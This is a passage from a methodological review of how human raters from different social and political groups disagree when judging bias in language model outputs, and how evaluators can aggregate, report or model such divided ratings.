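Attitude predicts people's answers much better. Guessing "biased" for people who object to all generalisations and "not biased" for the rest is right for 650 people, or 81 percent, and attitude accounts for 36 percent of the variation in answers. In this example it also explains the whole difference between the groups, because people with the same attitude are equally likely to answer "biased" in either group, and objecting to all generalisations is twice as common in A.

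A rater's group barely helps predict that person's answer, but it may still be important when choosing a panel. If five raters are drawn at random from group A, a majority will call the reply biased 41 percent of the time, compared with 16 percent for group B. Over thousands of similar replies, a researcher who hired only A raters would report a much higher bias rate than one who hired only B raters.

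Real attitudes may predict ratings less well than this example suggests. They may also predict ratings only because asking people whether toxic content is a problem is close to asking how they would label it. A strong correlation would then show that people are consistent, but wouldn't explain where their views come from. Demographics are less closely related to the rating task, and a researcher can usually learn them before anyone has seen an output.

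Fleisig and colleagues also argue for recruiting raters by group even when demographics predict ratings poorly. They say people from different backgrounds should have a say even if they often agree, and may differ on a few items without differing across a dataset. The conversation about the lynching tree may be such an item. A model that estimated only the average gap between Black and White raters would reveal little about a gap of 34 percentage points on one reply.

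### From safety and toxicity to social bias

None of these studies asked exactly the question that a rater of social bias answers.

| Data | What people rated | What the group results measure |
|---|---|---|
| DICES | Chatbot replies | Any of several safety problems, including unfair bias |
| DIVE | Images from text-to-image models | Harmfulness, with separate counts for bias images |
| D3 | Social media posts | Offensiveness |
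| The 2025 sexism study | Tweets | Sexism |

DIVE's bias images are the closest match, since a model made them and many involve stereotypes. However, *Insights on Disagreement Patterns in Multimodal Safety Perception across Diverse Rater Groups* points out that viewers may disagree about whom a picture shows, whereas a text that mentions an "Asian man" leaves no doubt about the group. Some disagreement about images may come from this ambiguity, which written replies often lack.

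The sexism study asked raters directly about a form of social bias, but it used tweets written by people. A model's replies are often more polite, and bias in them may be harder to notice. If so, fewer replies than tweets would be clear enough for raters to agree on, and differences between raters would account for more of the variation in ratings. This is a guess, but ratings of model outputs could test it.

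The DICES results are the hardest to apply to bias because they use a combined rating. A group may be strict about political endorsements and relaxed about stereotypes, and the combined rating would not show this. Researchers could repeat the group comparisons with the separate answers on unfair bias, though the question's narrow definition of unfair bias would still limit what they could learn.

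Instructions also affect how much raters disagree. DIVE asked people how harmful they personally found an image, which invites differences of opinion. Röttger and colleagues found that detailed guidelines greatly increased agreement about hateful posts, so a study with a detailed bias codebook might find smaller differences between groups than DIVE did, even if people's opinions differed just as much.

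The prompts in DIVE mention women and girls nearly twice as often as men and boys, and among ethnic groups they mention Black people disproportionately often. Women also gave higher harm scores than men, and Black raters gave higher scores than White raters. These raters may have been reacting to images of their own group, but the published comparisons don't match raters with the groups in the pictures, so they can't confirm this.

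DICES, DIVE and D3 did not group raters by disability, and a keyword search of DIVE's 1,000 prompts found disability-related terms in only ten. Their results therefore cannot show whether disabled raters would object more often than others when a model calls a wheelchair user "inspirational" for going to work.

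## When group disagreement is evidence of bias in the output

Suppose a study did find that disabled raters object more often than others when a model calls a wheelchair user "inspirational" for going to work. That would certainly be information about the raters. To count it as information about bias in the reply as well, a researcher needs three premises:

1. The difference would recur with new raters from the same groups.
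2. The raters are responding to the output, not just using the rating scale differently.
3. What they respond to is part of what "bias" means.

If all three premises are true, the difference is evidence, though not necessarily proof, that the output is biased. More ratings can test the first two premises, but the third depends on a definition. A group difference can satisfy the first two and still fail the third.

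### New raters and changed texts

Permutation tests and multilevel models estimate whether a difference between groups would recur, but recruiting new people from the same groups tests this directly. A difference that recurs may still not last. In an experiment in *Perceived Political Bias in LLMs Reduces Persuasive Abilities* (2026), some Americans read a message saying that ChatGPT is biased against their party. Among people who had not read it, Republicans were more likely than Democrats to believe that ChatGPT is biased against their party. The message increased this belief in both parties, and the difference between them was no longer significant, although nobody had changed the model. However, the question was about ChatGPT in general, and people may be harder to sway about a particular reply.

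The second premise fails if one group merely has a lower threshold. *Illusory interparty disagreement* (Solomon, Hall and colleagues, 2024) shows how easily a difference in thresholds can look like a disagreement about particular social groups. The researchers asked 3,357 Americans to imagine running a social media platform and decide whether to remove hateful posts, which varied randomly in target, author and severity. Democrats were roughly 10 to 20 percentage points more likely than Republicans to act against most kinds of post.

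Democrats removed more posts than Republicans did, whether the posts attacked Black people or White people, and both parties were more willing to remove posts attacking Black people or Jews than posts attacking White people. Looking only at posts attacking Black people could therefore suggest a disagreement about racism against Black people that the other comparisons don't support. Only the difference over posts attacking Palestinians depended on the target. Democrats were more likely to remove these than posts attacking White people, while Republicans treated the two alike. The rest of the gap between the parties may reflect views on free speech, since people can agree that a post is hateful and still disagree about removing it.

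Researchers can also test the second premise by changing the wording. In *Can AI Debias the News?* (2026), a language model reworded news headlines to remove slant. The effect on perceived bias differed between political groups, with no significant change among liberals. A fixed difference in how the groups use the scale would not explain why the effect differed.

### Targeted groups as better detectors

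If bias is a property of the text, a reader can miss it, and some readers may be better than others at noticing it. Members of a targeted group are plausibly among the better ones, because they are more likely to have heard an insult that outsiders don't recognise, to know which compliments usually come with low expectations, and to have seen what happens when people act on a stereotype.

Fleisig and colleagues use this argument to separate two meanings of "biased rater". If researchers treat the average label as the truth, a rater whose labels are far from the average is statistically biased, but not necessarily prejudiced. A rater from the affected community may know more about the context than the other raters, in which case the average label may reflect prejudice.

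*STAR* (2024), a study of people's attempts to provoke language models into bad behaviour, provides some support. Raters from the group a conversation targeted judged that the model had broken a rule on hate speech or stereotypes in 45 percent of cases, compared with 30 percent for other raters. Raters often disagreed about indirect references to the group and "positive" stereotypes, where inside knowledge should help. But when the researchers analysed the two rules separately, the difference was significant only for hate speech. The evidence is therefore weaker for stereotypes, which are closer to most social bias in model outputs.

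A group could also object more often because its members have a lower threshold for objecting. *Activating the Annotator* (2026) selects a post for raters only if someone with direct experience of the targeted group would plausibly find a different meaning in it, not merely react more strongly. Raters also explain each label in at least 50 words, so researchers can check whether they found a different meaning.

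Disagreement that comes from knowledge should also appear only where that knowledge is relevant. Raters who know how people use "inspirational" as a put-down should object more often than others to replies that use it this way, but no more often to other replies. Some raters who didn't know about this use should change their minds after hearing it explained.

Targeted groups don't always object more, though. *ModelCitizens* (2025) compares toxicity ratings from members of targeted groups with those from outsiders. For content about Asian people, outsiders more often accepted text that members found harmful than objected to text that members found harmless. The reverse was true for content about women, LGBTQ+ people and Jewish communities. The dataset's names for the two kinds of disagreement, "missed harm" and "amplified harm", imply that members are right in both cases. They may be, since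 people who are good at detecting harm avoid false alarms as well as misses. But the same results would appear if members and outsiders simply had different opinions.

Members of a targeted group also disagree among themselves. *IYKYK (But AI Doesn't)* (2026) examines reclaimed slurs, which are insults that some members have adopted for their own use. It argues that comparing insiders with outsiders cannot capture the range of attitudes within a community. If half of a group hears an insult and half does not, membership alone can't make a reader right. *When the Majority is Wrong* (2023) offers a more useful response, software that predicts when the targeted group's opinion differs from the majority's so that people can review the text. The paper also recommends particular care with texts that divide the targeted group itself.

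People may also object because the target is their own group, not because they know more. In *Perceiving and Countering Hate* (2024), people rated hateful posts as more hateful when the topic matched their own identity. *Human and LLM Biases in Hate Speech Annotations* (2024) found that this tendency was mild and not universal, though considerable among older people and Mormons. If a Mormon rater objects to a post about Mormons, the rating alone doesn't show whether they recognised a coded insult or simply disliked criticism of Mormons.

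### Bias as a relation between text and audience

On another view, a text is fair or demeaning only to someone. If "demeaning" means that members of a group would feel belittled, the disabled raters' reactions to "inspirational" are what the researcher wants to measure, and the researcher doesn't have to show that disabled people are better at detecting demeaning text. The same reply can be demeaning to one audience and not to another, so a difference between groups is part of the measurement.

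*A Practical Definition of Political Neutrality for AI* (Stray, 2025) defines neutrality relationally, by how people on each side of a controversial topic judge an answer. A neutral answer is one that as many people as possible on each side would say fairly includes their perspective, with the same percentage approving on each side. Stray calls this "maximum equal approval". People can approve of an answer without agreeing with it. To find the neutral answer, researchers survey people on each side about several candidate answers and choose the one with the highest level of approval that every side reaches.

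The next table gives an invented example.

| Candidate answer | Approval on side 1 | Approval on side 2 |
|---|---|---|
| P | 85% | 40% |
| Q | 55% | 55% |
| R | 70% | 66% |

Answer P has the highest approval on any one side, but the other side's approval is 45 points lower. Stray's definition counts that gap as a departure from neutrality, so the third premise is automatically true. The choice between Q and R is less obvious. Q would win if approval had to be exactly equal, but more people on both sides approve of R, and its minimum approval on either side, 66 percent, is the highest of the three answers. It would be odd to choose Q just to remove a gap of four points.

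Stray rejects a different relational definition, which says that a neutral model leaves people's opinions unchanged. He cites an experiment by Yujin Potter and others in which conversations with several language models moved voting intentions towards Joe Biden by up to two percentage points. He argues that this does not show the models were biased, because good arguments ought to persuade people. A model trained never to change anyone's mind might hide important facts or even lie.

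Equal approval has limits too, and Stray recommends it only as a default when nobody has more specific knowledge. If one side believes something false, an accurate answer may get unequal approval. The definition also suits debates between two sides better than many cases of social bias. Suppose a reply says that migrants have "infested" a hostel. Migrants would object, and people hostile to migrants might object to a version without the insult. Few people would think a neutral reply has to satisfy both groups equally. A researcher therefore has to decide whose approval counts, and on what question, before using the survey to measure bias.

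### The hostile media effect

The hardest case for inferring bias from group differences comes from a study of television news. In September 1982, Christian militiamen massacred civilians in two refugee camps in Beirut, and news programmes discussed how far Israel was responsible. For *The Hostile Media Phenomenon*, Vallone, Ross and Lepper (1985) showed 144 Stanford students the same 36 minutes of this coverage, in six segments from three American networks. Sixty-eight of the students were generally pro-Israeli, 27 were pro-Arab, and 49 had mixed or neutral views. The researchers had recruited members of pro-Israeli and pro-Arab student associations to get enough partisans.

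| Students' judgements | Pro-Israeli | Neutral | Pro-Arab |
|---|---|---|---|
| Treatment of Israel, from 1 (biased against) to 9 (biased in favour), with 5 as fair | 2.9 | 3.8 | 6.7 |
| Share of references to Israel that were favourable | 16% | 19% | 42% |
| Share of references to Israel that were unfavourable | 57% | 54% | 26% |
| Share of neutral viewers who would become more negative towards Israel | 68% | 65% | 37% |

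Each side thought the coverage favoured the other, and each expected it to turn neutral viewers against its own cause. Vallone and colleagues suggest two reasons. First, people who believe the facts overwhelmingly support their side will consider balanced coverage unfair, because it makes the two sides' cases look more equal than they think they are. Second, the two sides noticed or remembered different content, as their counts of favourable references suggest. The difference in perceived bias remained after the researchers adjusted for perceived content, so both reasons seem to have contributed.

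This difference probably satisfies the first premise, because it was very large and other researchers have since found similar effects in many settings. A difference in strictness can't explain it, since the two sides saw bias in opposite directions. But each side was comparing the coverage with its own beliefs about the conflict. If bias means unfairness by a standard that both sides share, the third premise fails. The split doesn't show that the coverage was biased, because fair coverage could also have produced it.

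Equal approval gives a different result because the two partisan groups were about equally dissatisfied, with average ratings 2.1 points below "fair" and 1.7 points above it. Stray's standard also depends on whether different coverage could have satisfied more people on both sides. The highest equal approval possible may still be quite low if partisans reject anything short of their own view.

A form with only "biased" and "not biased" as options would have hidden the dispute. Many students on both sides would presumably have ticked "biased", and their labels would have counted as agreement in alpha. Detecting a hostile media effect requires asking raters whom the bias is against.

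Neutral raters' judgments do not establish which group is right. On every measure, the neutral students' averages were closer to the pro-Israeli students'. But only the neutral students who knew relatively little about the conflict shared the pro-Israeli view, while better-informed neutral students were midway between the two sides. Vallone and colleagues also warn that people who call themselves neutral may lean towards one side without realising it, and they decline to say which group was right.

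The study also weakens the argument that knowledge makes people better at detecting bias. On both sides, students who reported knowing more saw more bias against their side. The correlation between knowledge and perceived bias against Israel was 0.31 among pro-Israeli students and −0.41 among pro-Arab students. More knowledge can't have brought both groups closer to the truth if it moved them in opposite directions. However, these were self-ratings, and students who claimed to know more were also more emotionally involved.

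The hostile media effect does not appear everywhere. In a telephone survey by the same researchers before the 1980 presidential election, 66 percent of 160 voters said the media had generally been fair, although nearly all of those who saw bias thought it was against their own candidate. After the election, the researchers asked supporters of both candidates, few of whom still cared much about the campaign, to rate particular articles and found no general tendency to see hostile bias. A rater from a targeted group is therefore not automatically a partisan, but a panel recruited from campaign groups might show the effect even when the replies are fair.

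### When opposed groups agree

Forty years later, the political scientists Sean Westwood, Justin Grimmer and Andrew Hall ran a similar test on language models. According to Polarization Research Lab's *Model Slant dashboard shows how American partisans view LLMs* (2025), 10,007 Americans compared pairs of anonymous answers and judged their political slant, making 180,126 evaluations across 24 models and 30 political topics. If the hostile media effect had dominated, Republicans would have seen the answers as left-leaning and Democrats as right-leaning.

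Republicans and Democrats mostly agreed on the direction of the slant. Harrison (2025), in *Popular AI Models Show Partisan Bias When Asked to Talk Politics*, reports that on 18 of the 30 questions, both parties perceived nearly all the models' answers as left-leaning. Republicans saw a left-wing slant in the models of all eight companies, and Democrats saw one in those of seven, though Republicans saw a stronger slant. In Free Systems' *AI’s Political Architecture*, Hall describes a later round with models released by late summer 2025. Democrats saw less slant than Republicans did in every model but still considered three of the five left-leaning.

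Agreement between opposed groups can be stronger evidence about bias than disagreement, because their loyalties push their judgments in different directions. The next table illustrates this with invented figures, in which half the answers are slanted, half are fair, and partisans often think even a fair answer is biased against them.

| What the two sides report | Share of slanted answers | Share of fair answers | Probability that an answer with this result is slanted |
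|---|---|---|---|
| Each sees bias against itself | 60% | 60% | 50% |
| Both see the same slant | 35% | 5% | 87.5% |
| Both see no slant | 5% | 35% | 12.5% |

A split leaves the probability that an answer is slanted at 50 percent because splits are equally common for slanted and fair answers. When both sides report the same slant, the probability rises to 35/(35 + 5), or 87.5 percent. A split would be evidence of slant if it were more common for slanted answers than for fair ones, so researchers also need to know how their raters respond to fair answers.

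Opposed groups can agree because they share an expectation. Many Americans may have heard that chatbots lean left and judged the answers accordingly. But the participants didn't know which model had written which answer, so that belief can't easily explain why they saw about four times as much slant in OpenAI's models as in Google's. This difference must come mainly from the answers themselves.

Changing the output also changed the ratings. When the researchers instructed models to be neutral, people perceived less left-wing slant, and the effect was greatest among Republicans. On the death penalty, for instance, an Alibaba model argued for abolition without mentioning victims' families or deterrence, and people rated its answer as left-leaning. A neutral answer from a Google model gave strong arguments for both sides. Leaving out one side's main arguments is part of what people ordinarily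 mean by slant, so the third premise is plausible here too.

Hall acknowledges that how neutral an answer seems does not establish whether it is correct. This matters less for most of the study's topics, which depend on values. Social bias raises a further problem, because agreement is strong evidence only if the groups would otherwise tend to disagree. Agreement between disabled and other raters that a reply is demeaning to disabled people may be good evidence, but the same agreement within a panel that has no disabled members is much weaker.

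### Rating matched outputs

To test whether a split among raters comes from the output, researchers can change only the social group a reply mentions and see whether the split changes too. For example, one version could call a wheelchair user "inspirational" for going to work every day, and the other could say the same of a new father.

| Who is "inspirational" | Disabled raters who say "biased" | Other raters who say "biased" |
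|---|---|---|
| A wheelchair user | 60% | 20% |
| A new father | 15% | 10% |

The gap falls from 40 points to 5 when the reply is about a father. Part of that fall could occur because a difference in thresholds matters less when a reply is obviously harmless. Comparing odds helps to allow for this. The disabled raters' odds of saying "biased" are 6 times the other raters' odds for the wheelchair version (60/40 against 20/80), but only 1.6 times for the father version. If the groups differed only in threshold, the ratio should be roughly the same for both versions, and about 40 percent of the disabled raters would have objected to the father version.

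The split therefore depends on the combination of the word and the group, as the second premise requires. However, one pair of replies is weak evidence, and a real study would need many pairs. The first ratio is 3.8 times the second, but each percentage comes from 100 people, so the 95 percent interval for the 3.8 runs from about 1.3 to 11.

Enock, Margetts and Bright (2025), in *Ingroup bias is prevalent in user reports of hate and abuse online*, ran a very similar test with social media comments that they had written or adapted. In each of five experiments, between 310 and 320 Americans read 24 abusive comments and 24 mildly critical ones and flagged any they would report. Each comment had the same wording for everyone, but the side of the dispute it targeted varied from person to person. For instance, one abusive comment called either Republicans or Democrats "truly vermin in human form",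 and one critical comment said that they "focus on the wrong issues".

| Dispute | Abuse of own side flagged | Abuse of other side flagged | Criticism of own side flagged | Criticism of other side flagged |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Political party | 50.5% | 43.8% | 2.0% | 0.5% |
| Vaccination | 55.3% | 49.4% | 2.8% | 0.4% |
| Climate change | 56.5% | 48.6% | 4.6% | 0.5% |
| Abortion, one target per person | 65.4% | 53.7% | 5.0% | 1.0% |
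| Abortion, both targets | 60.4% | 56.6% | 4.5% | 2.5% |

The wording of a comment affected flagging far more than its target did, but people in every experiment were also more likely to flag a comment about their own side. In the first experiment, this changed which party flagged more. When the abuse was about Republicans, Republicans flagged it in 54.9 percent of their decisions and Democrats in 45.6 percent. When it was about Democrats, Republicans flagged it in 41.8 percent and Democrats in 46.1 percent. Nearly all of the change came from Republicans, although in the other disputes both sides favoured their own in at least some comparisons.

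When raters disagree according to whether a text targets their own group, that does not prove that the targeted group understands the text better. Nobody needs inside knowledge to recognise a call to hang a party's supporters as abuse, so if raters split by party over it, loyalty is a more likely explanation than better detection.

A second pair of replies can help separate loyalty from knowledge. Suppose one reply says the wheelchair user is "often late for meetings" and the other says the same of the new father. If disabled raters object out of loyalty, they should object more than others to this criticism of a wheelchair user. If 25 percent of disabled raters and 20 percent of the rest call it biased, loyalty can't easily explain the 40-point gap for "inspirational". The disabled raters are probably responding to what the word implies about disabled people. A researcher still has to decide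 whether that implication counts as bias.

In the last experiment by Enock and colleagues, the gap was 3.8 points when each person saw abuse of both sides in the abortion dispute, compared with 11.7 when each person saw abuse of only one side. Seeing both targets may have reminded people to apply the same standard. To reduce the effect of loyalty, researchers could therefore show each rater replies about several groups, but they should avoid showing both versions of the same reply, because that would reveal the purpose of the test.

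In other experiments, the target mattered less. In *Ideology and free speech values predict content moderation preferences*, Theocharis, Kosmidis and colleagues showed people in ten countries a standard hateful post and varied only its target. Support for action against the post was widespread and differed little between targets. *Partisan conflict over content moderation is more than disagreement about facts* uses a similar design with 1,120 Democrats and Republicans, who were told that the headlines they saw were false. The study varied which party each headline favoured, to separate a general difference between the parties over removing content from a wish to protect one's own party.

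Some replies cannot be matched with a version about another group, because changing the group would change much more than a name. The phrase "the lynching tree", which divided Black and White raters in DICES-350, gets its meaning from the history of violence against Black Americans. For such replies, researchers have to rely on raters' reasons and on what historians know.

Studies of language models have mostly matched the prompts instead of the outputs. In the human study for *Adaptive Generation of Bias-Eliciting Questions for LLMs*, each participant saw 16 questions. A model had answered each question several times, with only the social group changed, and participants judged whether its answers differed significantly between groups. This tests whether the model treats groups differently, but it can't isolate what raters respond to, because the answers may differ in many ways besides the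 social group.

Raters can also disagree about matched prompts. In *Large language models perpetuate bias in palliative care* (2025), graders compared answers to pairs of questions about patients from different groups. They judged that 91 percent of the answers should not have differed within a pair, and found bias in 26 percent overall, but the rate at which they found bias varied significantly from grader to grader. These differences between individual graders may be unrelated to the graders' social groups.

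*Decoding Biases* (2024) came closer to the necessary data. Three crowdworkers rated each of about 600 pairs of prompts that differed in gender, along with the models' answers. Comparing women's and men's ratings might have shown whether their disagreement changed with the gender in the prompt, but the researchers merged the three ratings by majority vote or average.

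## Using divided ratings to evaluate a model

When researchers merge divided ratings by majority vote, the result can depend on who is on the panel. Suppose six raters judge the ten outputs in Table 1. If four come from group A and two from group B, the A raters outvote the B raters on items 7 to 10, and the model's bias rate is 60 percent. If two come from group A and four from group B, the bias rate for the same outputs is 20 percent.

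| Panel | Bias rate by majority vote | Average share of raters who say "biased" |
|---|---|---|
| Four A, two B | 60% | 47% |
| Three A, three B | 20% or 60%, depending on how ties count | 40% |
| Two A, four B | 20% | 33% |

Averaging the ratings reduces the gap but doesn't eliminate it. The problem is most serious when different panels rate different models. If the first panel rated model X and the last rated an equally biased model Y, a majority vote would make X look three times as biased as Y.

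Fleisig and colleagues, citing Plank, point out that most perspectivist papers still score their systems against merged labels. They think this is because a model usually gives one answer, and researchers can measure that answer's quality only by its closeness to the merged label. There are several alternatives, each with its own assumptions.

### Publishing every label

The simplest alternative is to publish one row for each rating, with the label, the rater's group and a code for the rater. Readers can then merge the ratings in their own way or calculate agreement within a group. This assumes that the raters were careful and that publishing their details does them no harm.

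Detailed rater profiles can identify people, especially in small groups, and Fleisig and colleagues describe a trade-off between rich data and raters' privacy. A researcher can reduce the risk by publishing only the counts for each group, such as "item 7: three of three A raters, none of three B raters". These counts are enough to calculate alpha overall and within each group, but they don't show whether one person was unusually strict.

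A researcher who keeps every label also keeps the careless ones, and could excuse poor work by calling it a difference in perspective. Fleisig and colleagues expect perspectivist methods to find limited use until researchers can maintain quality without discarding disagreement. They recommend mixing in control items on which no reasonable person would disagree, such as a reply that calls migrants vermin and a recipe for soup. They also recommend checking how long raters took and whether their answers to similar questions are consistent.

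A rater who fails such checks has probably been careless, but a careful rater may still disagree with the majority. In the panel with four A raters and two B raters, a researcher who removed people for disagreeing with the majority would drop both B raters. Alpha would rise to 1, the bias rate would stay at 60 percent, and the results would no longer show that anyone had disagreed.

### Reporting a rate for each group

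A researcher can also report that the bias rate in Table 1 is 60 percent according to group A and 20 percent according to group B. These figures stay the same however many people from each group take part, as long as new members rate like the old ones. But two groups can object to different outputs at the same rate, so the report should also show which outputs they agree on.

| Majority verdict within each group | Table 1 | Table 2 | Table 3 |
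|---|---|---|---|
| Both groups say "biased" | 20% | 20% | 20% |
| Only group A says "biased" | 40% | 20% | 20% |
| Only group B says "biased" | 0% | 20% | 20% |
| Neither says "biased" | 40% | 40% | 40% |

Tables 2 and 3 have identical columns, although the groups in Table 3 are divided internally. Readers need the alpha within each group to tell the tables apart. This alpha is often low in real data, as in DICES-350, so a group's rate is an average over people who often disagree, and shouldn't be presented as the group's view.

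Someone has to choose the groups, and critics can fairly say that this choice shapes the result. Hiring whoever is available and taking a vote also shapes it, because the largest group gets the most weight without anyone deciding that it should. A researcher can at least choose the groups before seeing the ratings, based on who will use the model and whom its outputs describe.

Another option is to group raters by how they rate. *Beyond Majority Voting* puts raters who tend to agree into clusters and trains software to predict each cluster's labels. This method predicted labels better than training on majority votes or modelling every rater separately, and it needed less computation than training one model per rater. For evaluation, though, the members of a cluster agree because the method selected them for agreeing, so their agreement is evidence of a shared perspective only if it recurs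 on new items. Evaluators also can't recruit new members of a cluster without first asking people to rate items.

### Scoring against the full range of labels

Some systems predict how people will rate an output, and an automated judge can too. Researchers can compare these predictions with the share of raters who chose each label, called a soft label, instead of with the majority label. *LeWiDi-2025 at NLPerspectives* (Leonardelli, Casola and colleagues, 2025) describes a competition that used two measures of this kind.

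For unordered categories, they add up the absolute differences between the predicted and actual shares (the Manhattan distance), so lower scores are better. Half of the raters call item 7 in Table 1 biased. A system that predicts 60 percent is off by 0.1 on each label and scores 0.2, while one that predicts 100 percent scores 1.

For graded scales they use the Wasserstein or earth mover's distance, which also counts how far each misplaced rating would have to move. Occhipinti, Piergentili and Guerini (2026), in *LLM-as-a-Demographic*, give an example in which four men and four women rated how offensive a Reddit comment was on a five-point scale. Two men chose the second point and two the third. Two women chose the lowest point, one the middle and one the highest. Both groups average 2.5, so a comparison of averages finds no difference. To calculate the distance, take the share of each group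 at or below each point and add up the gaps:

|0 − 0.5| + |0.5 − 0.5| + |1 − 0.75| + |1 − 0.75| = 1

The women's ratings would have to move by one step on average to match the men's, out of a possible four.

Using soft labels means assuming that the panel represents the people whose opinions matter and is large enough to show how they divide. With three raters, the share who say "biased" can only be 0, 33, 67 or 100 percent, so a soft label can never show that a population is evenly divided. Soft labels also leave out who gave which rating. Each output has the same soft label in Tables 1, 2 and 3, so a system could predict every soft label perfectly without learning anything about the groups.

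### Predicting each rater

To keep that information, researchers can train software to predict each person's label. An influential early example, *Dealing with Disagreements* (Mostafazadeh Davani, Díaz and Prabhakaran, 2021), used 27,665 social media posts that 18 people had labelled for hate speech, with at least three labels per post. The network has shared layers trained on all the labels and a separate final layer for each rater, trained only on that person's labels. It predicts how each of the 18 would label a new post, including those who never rated anything like it.

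Although the method was designed to preserve disagreement, it also predicted the majority label slightly better than a network trained on majority labels. It scored 59.5 on F1, a measure that combines missed cases and false alarms, while the other network scored 57.3. Training took 22 minutes, compared with 21 for the other network. Variation among the 18 predictions also tracked real disagreement better than the usual measures of a network's confidence, so a researcher could use that variation to choose posts for people to review.

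The method needs many labels from each person. On a second dataset, about emotions, 29 of the 82 raters had given fewer than 1,000 labels in the training data, and the method beat majority training on only two of six emotions. After Mostafazadeh Davani and colleagues removed the less active raters, it did better on four, though the ranges of scores still overlapped. Removing less active raters is risky in a study of social bias if they include members of small groups.

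The 2025 competition tested newer systems. Fifteen teams submitted predictions for up to four tasks, and some predicted individual raters' answers as well as soft labels. The table compares the best system on each task with a baseline that always gives the most common answer.

| Task | Raters | Error of the best system | Error of the baseline |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sarcasm, six-point scale | 872 | 0.156 | 0.239 |
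| Irony, yes or no | 506 | 0.289 | 0.316 |
| Whether two questions mean the same, 11-point scale | 4 | 0.080 | 0.362 |
| Whether one sentence follows from another | 4 | 0.124 | 0.345 |

*For graded scales, the error is the average distance from a rater's score as a share of the scale. For the others, it is the share of wrong predictions.*

None of the tasks concerns social bias. The irony task is perhaps the closest in form, because many different people gave subjective yes-or-no answers. Only the best system did significantly better than the baseline on that task, and it still got about 29 percent of individual labels wrong. The large gains came on the tasks with only four raters, who also explained their labels, and the leading systems used those explanations.

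The overall winner was a language model that was given examples of a rater's earlier labels before predicting the next one. These examples greatly improved its predictions, while demographic information made almost no difference. Smaller fine-tuned models benefited more from demographic information, and one team found nationality and ethnicity the most useful. The three best systems also produced their soft labels by predicting each rater's label and combining the predictions.

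Every rater in the test data also appeared in the training data, so the competition did not test predictions for new people, as Leonardelli and colleagues acknowledge. An evaluator could use such a system to predict how a known panel would rate more outputs, but the competition provides no evidence that the system can predict the ratings of people who are not in its training data.

### Choosing a jury

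In *Jury Learning*, Gordon, Patel and colleagues (2022) make the choice of panel explicit by having the evaluator specify a jury, for example six women and six men divided evenly among four racial groups. The software draws raters who fit the description, predicts how each would rate a comment and averages the predictions. It repeats this with 100 juries and takes the median result. It can also find the smallest change in the jury's composition that would reverse the verdict.

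In one study, researchers asked moderators of online communities to design juries for judging toxic comments and analysed 16 of the designs. Compared with the raters behind the standard classifier's data, 74 percent of whom were White, the juries had 2.9 times as many non-White members and 31.5 times as many non-binary members. On average, the juries' verdicts differed from the standard classifier's on 14 percent of comments. Pairs of raters had given different labels to these comments 46 percent of the time, compared with 37 percent for the rest.

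The new juries may not account for all of that 14 percent. The standard classifier was a different kind of model, and the jury system also predicted the ordinary average label better, with a typical error of 0.27 points instead of 0.41. The jury system would therefore probably have reversed some verdicts even with the original mix of raters. A fairer test of jury composition would run the same system with both juries.

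If real people have rated the outputs, an evaluator can draw juries from those raters without predicting any ratings. In Table 1, a jury of five with three A seats gives a bias rate of 60 percent, and swapping one seat lowers it to 20 percent. A jury is as sensitive to its composition as any majority vote, but it has the advantage that its composition is public, so other people can object to it. Gordon and colleagues compare this to a procedure in American courts that lets lawyers object when a juror is removed on improper grounds.

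Some objections to a jury will be justified, because a minority view can be mistaken or prejudiced. Gordon and colleagues say that if someone selects racist jurors, the resulting model will be racist. But a researcher can keep a label without giving it weight. Suppose items 7 to 10 demean migrants, and the B raters explain that migrants deserve it. A researcher can publish the B raters' labels and still give those raters no seats on the jury, provided the report states the reason. If the B raters instead explain that the replies quote an insult to condemn it, the A raters may have misread the replies. The labels are the same in both cases, so the researcher needs the raters' reasons to decide.

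### Reaching one decision

A company must eventually decide whether to release a model, however divided the ratings are. It needs a rule for turning the ratings into a decision, and different rules can favour different models. The next table gives invented bias rates for two models.

| | Group A | Group B | Average of the groups | Higher of the two |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model M | 12% | 4% | 8% | 12% |
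| Model N | 9% | 9% | 9% | 9% |

A company that minimises the average will choose M, and one that minimises the rate in the worst-affected group will choose N. The second rule makes sense if members of group A would bear most of the harm. But it becomes unreliable with many small groups, since the highest of 20 uncertain rates is likely to be high partly by chance.

Ratings can't show which rule is right. A company should choose one before it sees the results, because afterwards it could pick whichever rule favours the model it wants to release. Gordon and colleagues also warn that platforms might use a jury to avoid blame, and argue that the organisation deploying a system remains responsible for its decisions.

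### Choosing an automated judge

Researchers who check automated judges against human ratings usually prefer the judge that best matches the majority label. *Validating LLM-as-a-Judge Systems under Rating Indeterminacy* shows that this method can select the wrong judge when a single rater considers more than one label reasonable. A form that allows only one label doesn't record the others the rater would accept, and a person and an automated judge that accept the same labels may choose different ones.

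Suppose people rate 100 replies. They find 20 clearly biased, 50 clearly not biased, and 30 for which either label is reasonable. When they have to choose, they call those 30 "not biased". Judge X accepts the same labels as the people, but when it has to choose, it calls the 30 "biased". Judge Y accepts only "not biased" for the 30 and misses five of the clearly biased replies.

| | Judge X | Judge Y |
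|---|---|---|
| Matches people's single label | 70% | 95% |
| Matches the full set of labels people accept | 100% | 65% |
| Accepts "biased" for the 50 replies that people think could be biased | 50 | 15 |

Y is a much better judge than X by the usual method. But a company that wants to review every reply someone could reasonably call biased needs X, because Y would miss 35 of them.

If each rater gives only one label, researchers can't work out afterwards which labels that rater found reasonable. When 40 percent of raters say "biased", perhaps those raters see only bias and the rest see none, or perhaps all the raters find both labels reasonable and 40 percent happened to pick "biased". The paper proves that single labels are enough only if the form tells raters what to do when several labels fit, for instance by offering a "maybe" option for that case. The DyMT-ESB form had no such option.

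In the published paper's experiments with 11 rating tasks and nine language models, judges chosen by the standard method performed up to 31 percent worse than those chosen by comparing full sets of acceptable labels. In an earlier version of the paper with eight models, the standard method ranked Mistral Small second worst on a toxicity task, although that model was the best judge by the paper's own standard.

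The human ratings in these experiments were partly simulated because the original raters had given only single labels. The researchers varied the probability that someone who chose the negative label would also have accepted the positive one. When this probability was below about 20 to 30 percent, comparing the judge with the spread of people's single labels worked nearly as well as comparing full sets of acceptable labels. How much worse the standard method performs in practice therefore depends on how often real raters find both labels reasonable.

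In the simulations, collecting both a single label and every label that fits for just 100 items was enough to correct the rest of the data fairly well. The paper's first recommendation is still to write instructions that say which label to choose when several fit. If that is impossible, researchers should let raters select all the labels that fit, which multi-valued alpha also allows.

This doesn't help when each rater sees only one reasonable label and that label differs between groups. The evaluator would still need to report the judge's agreement with each group separately.

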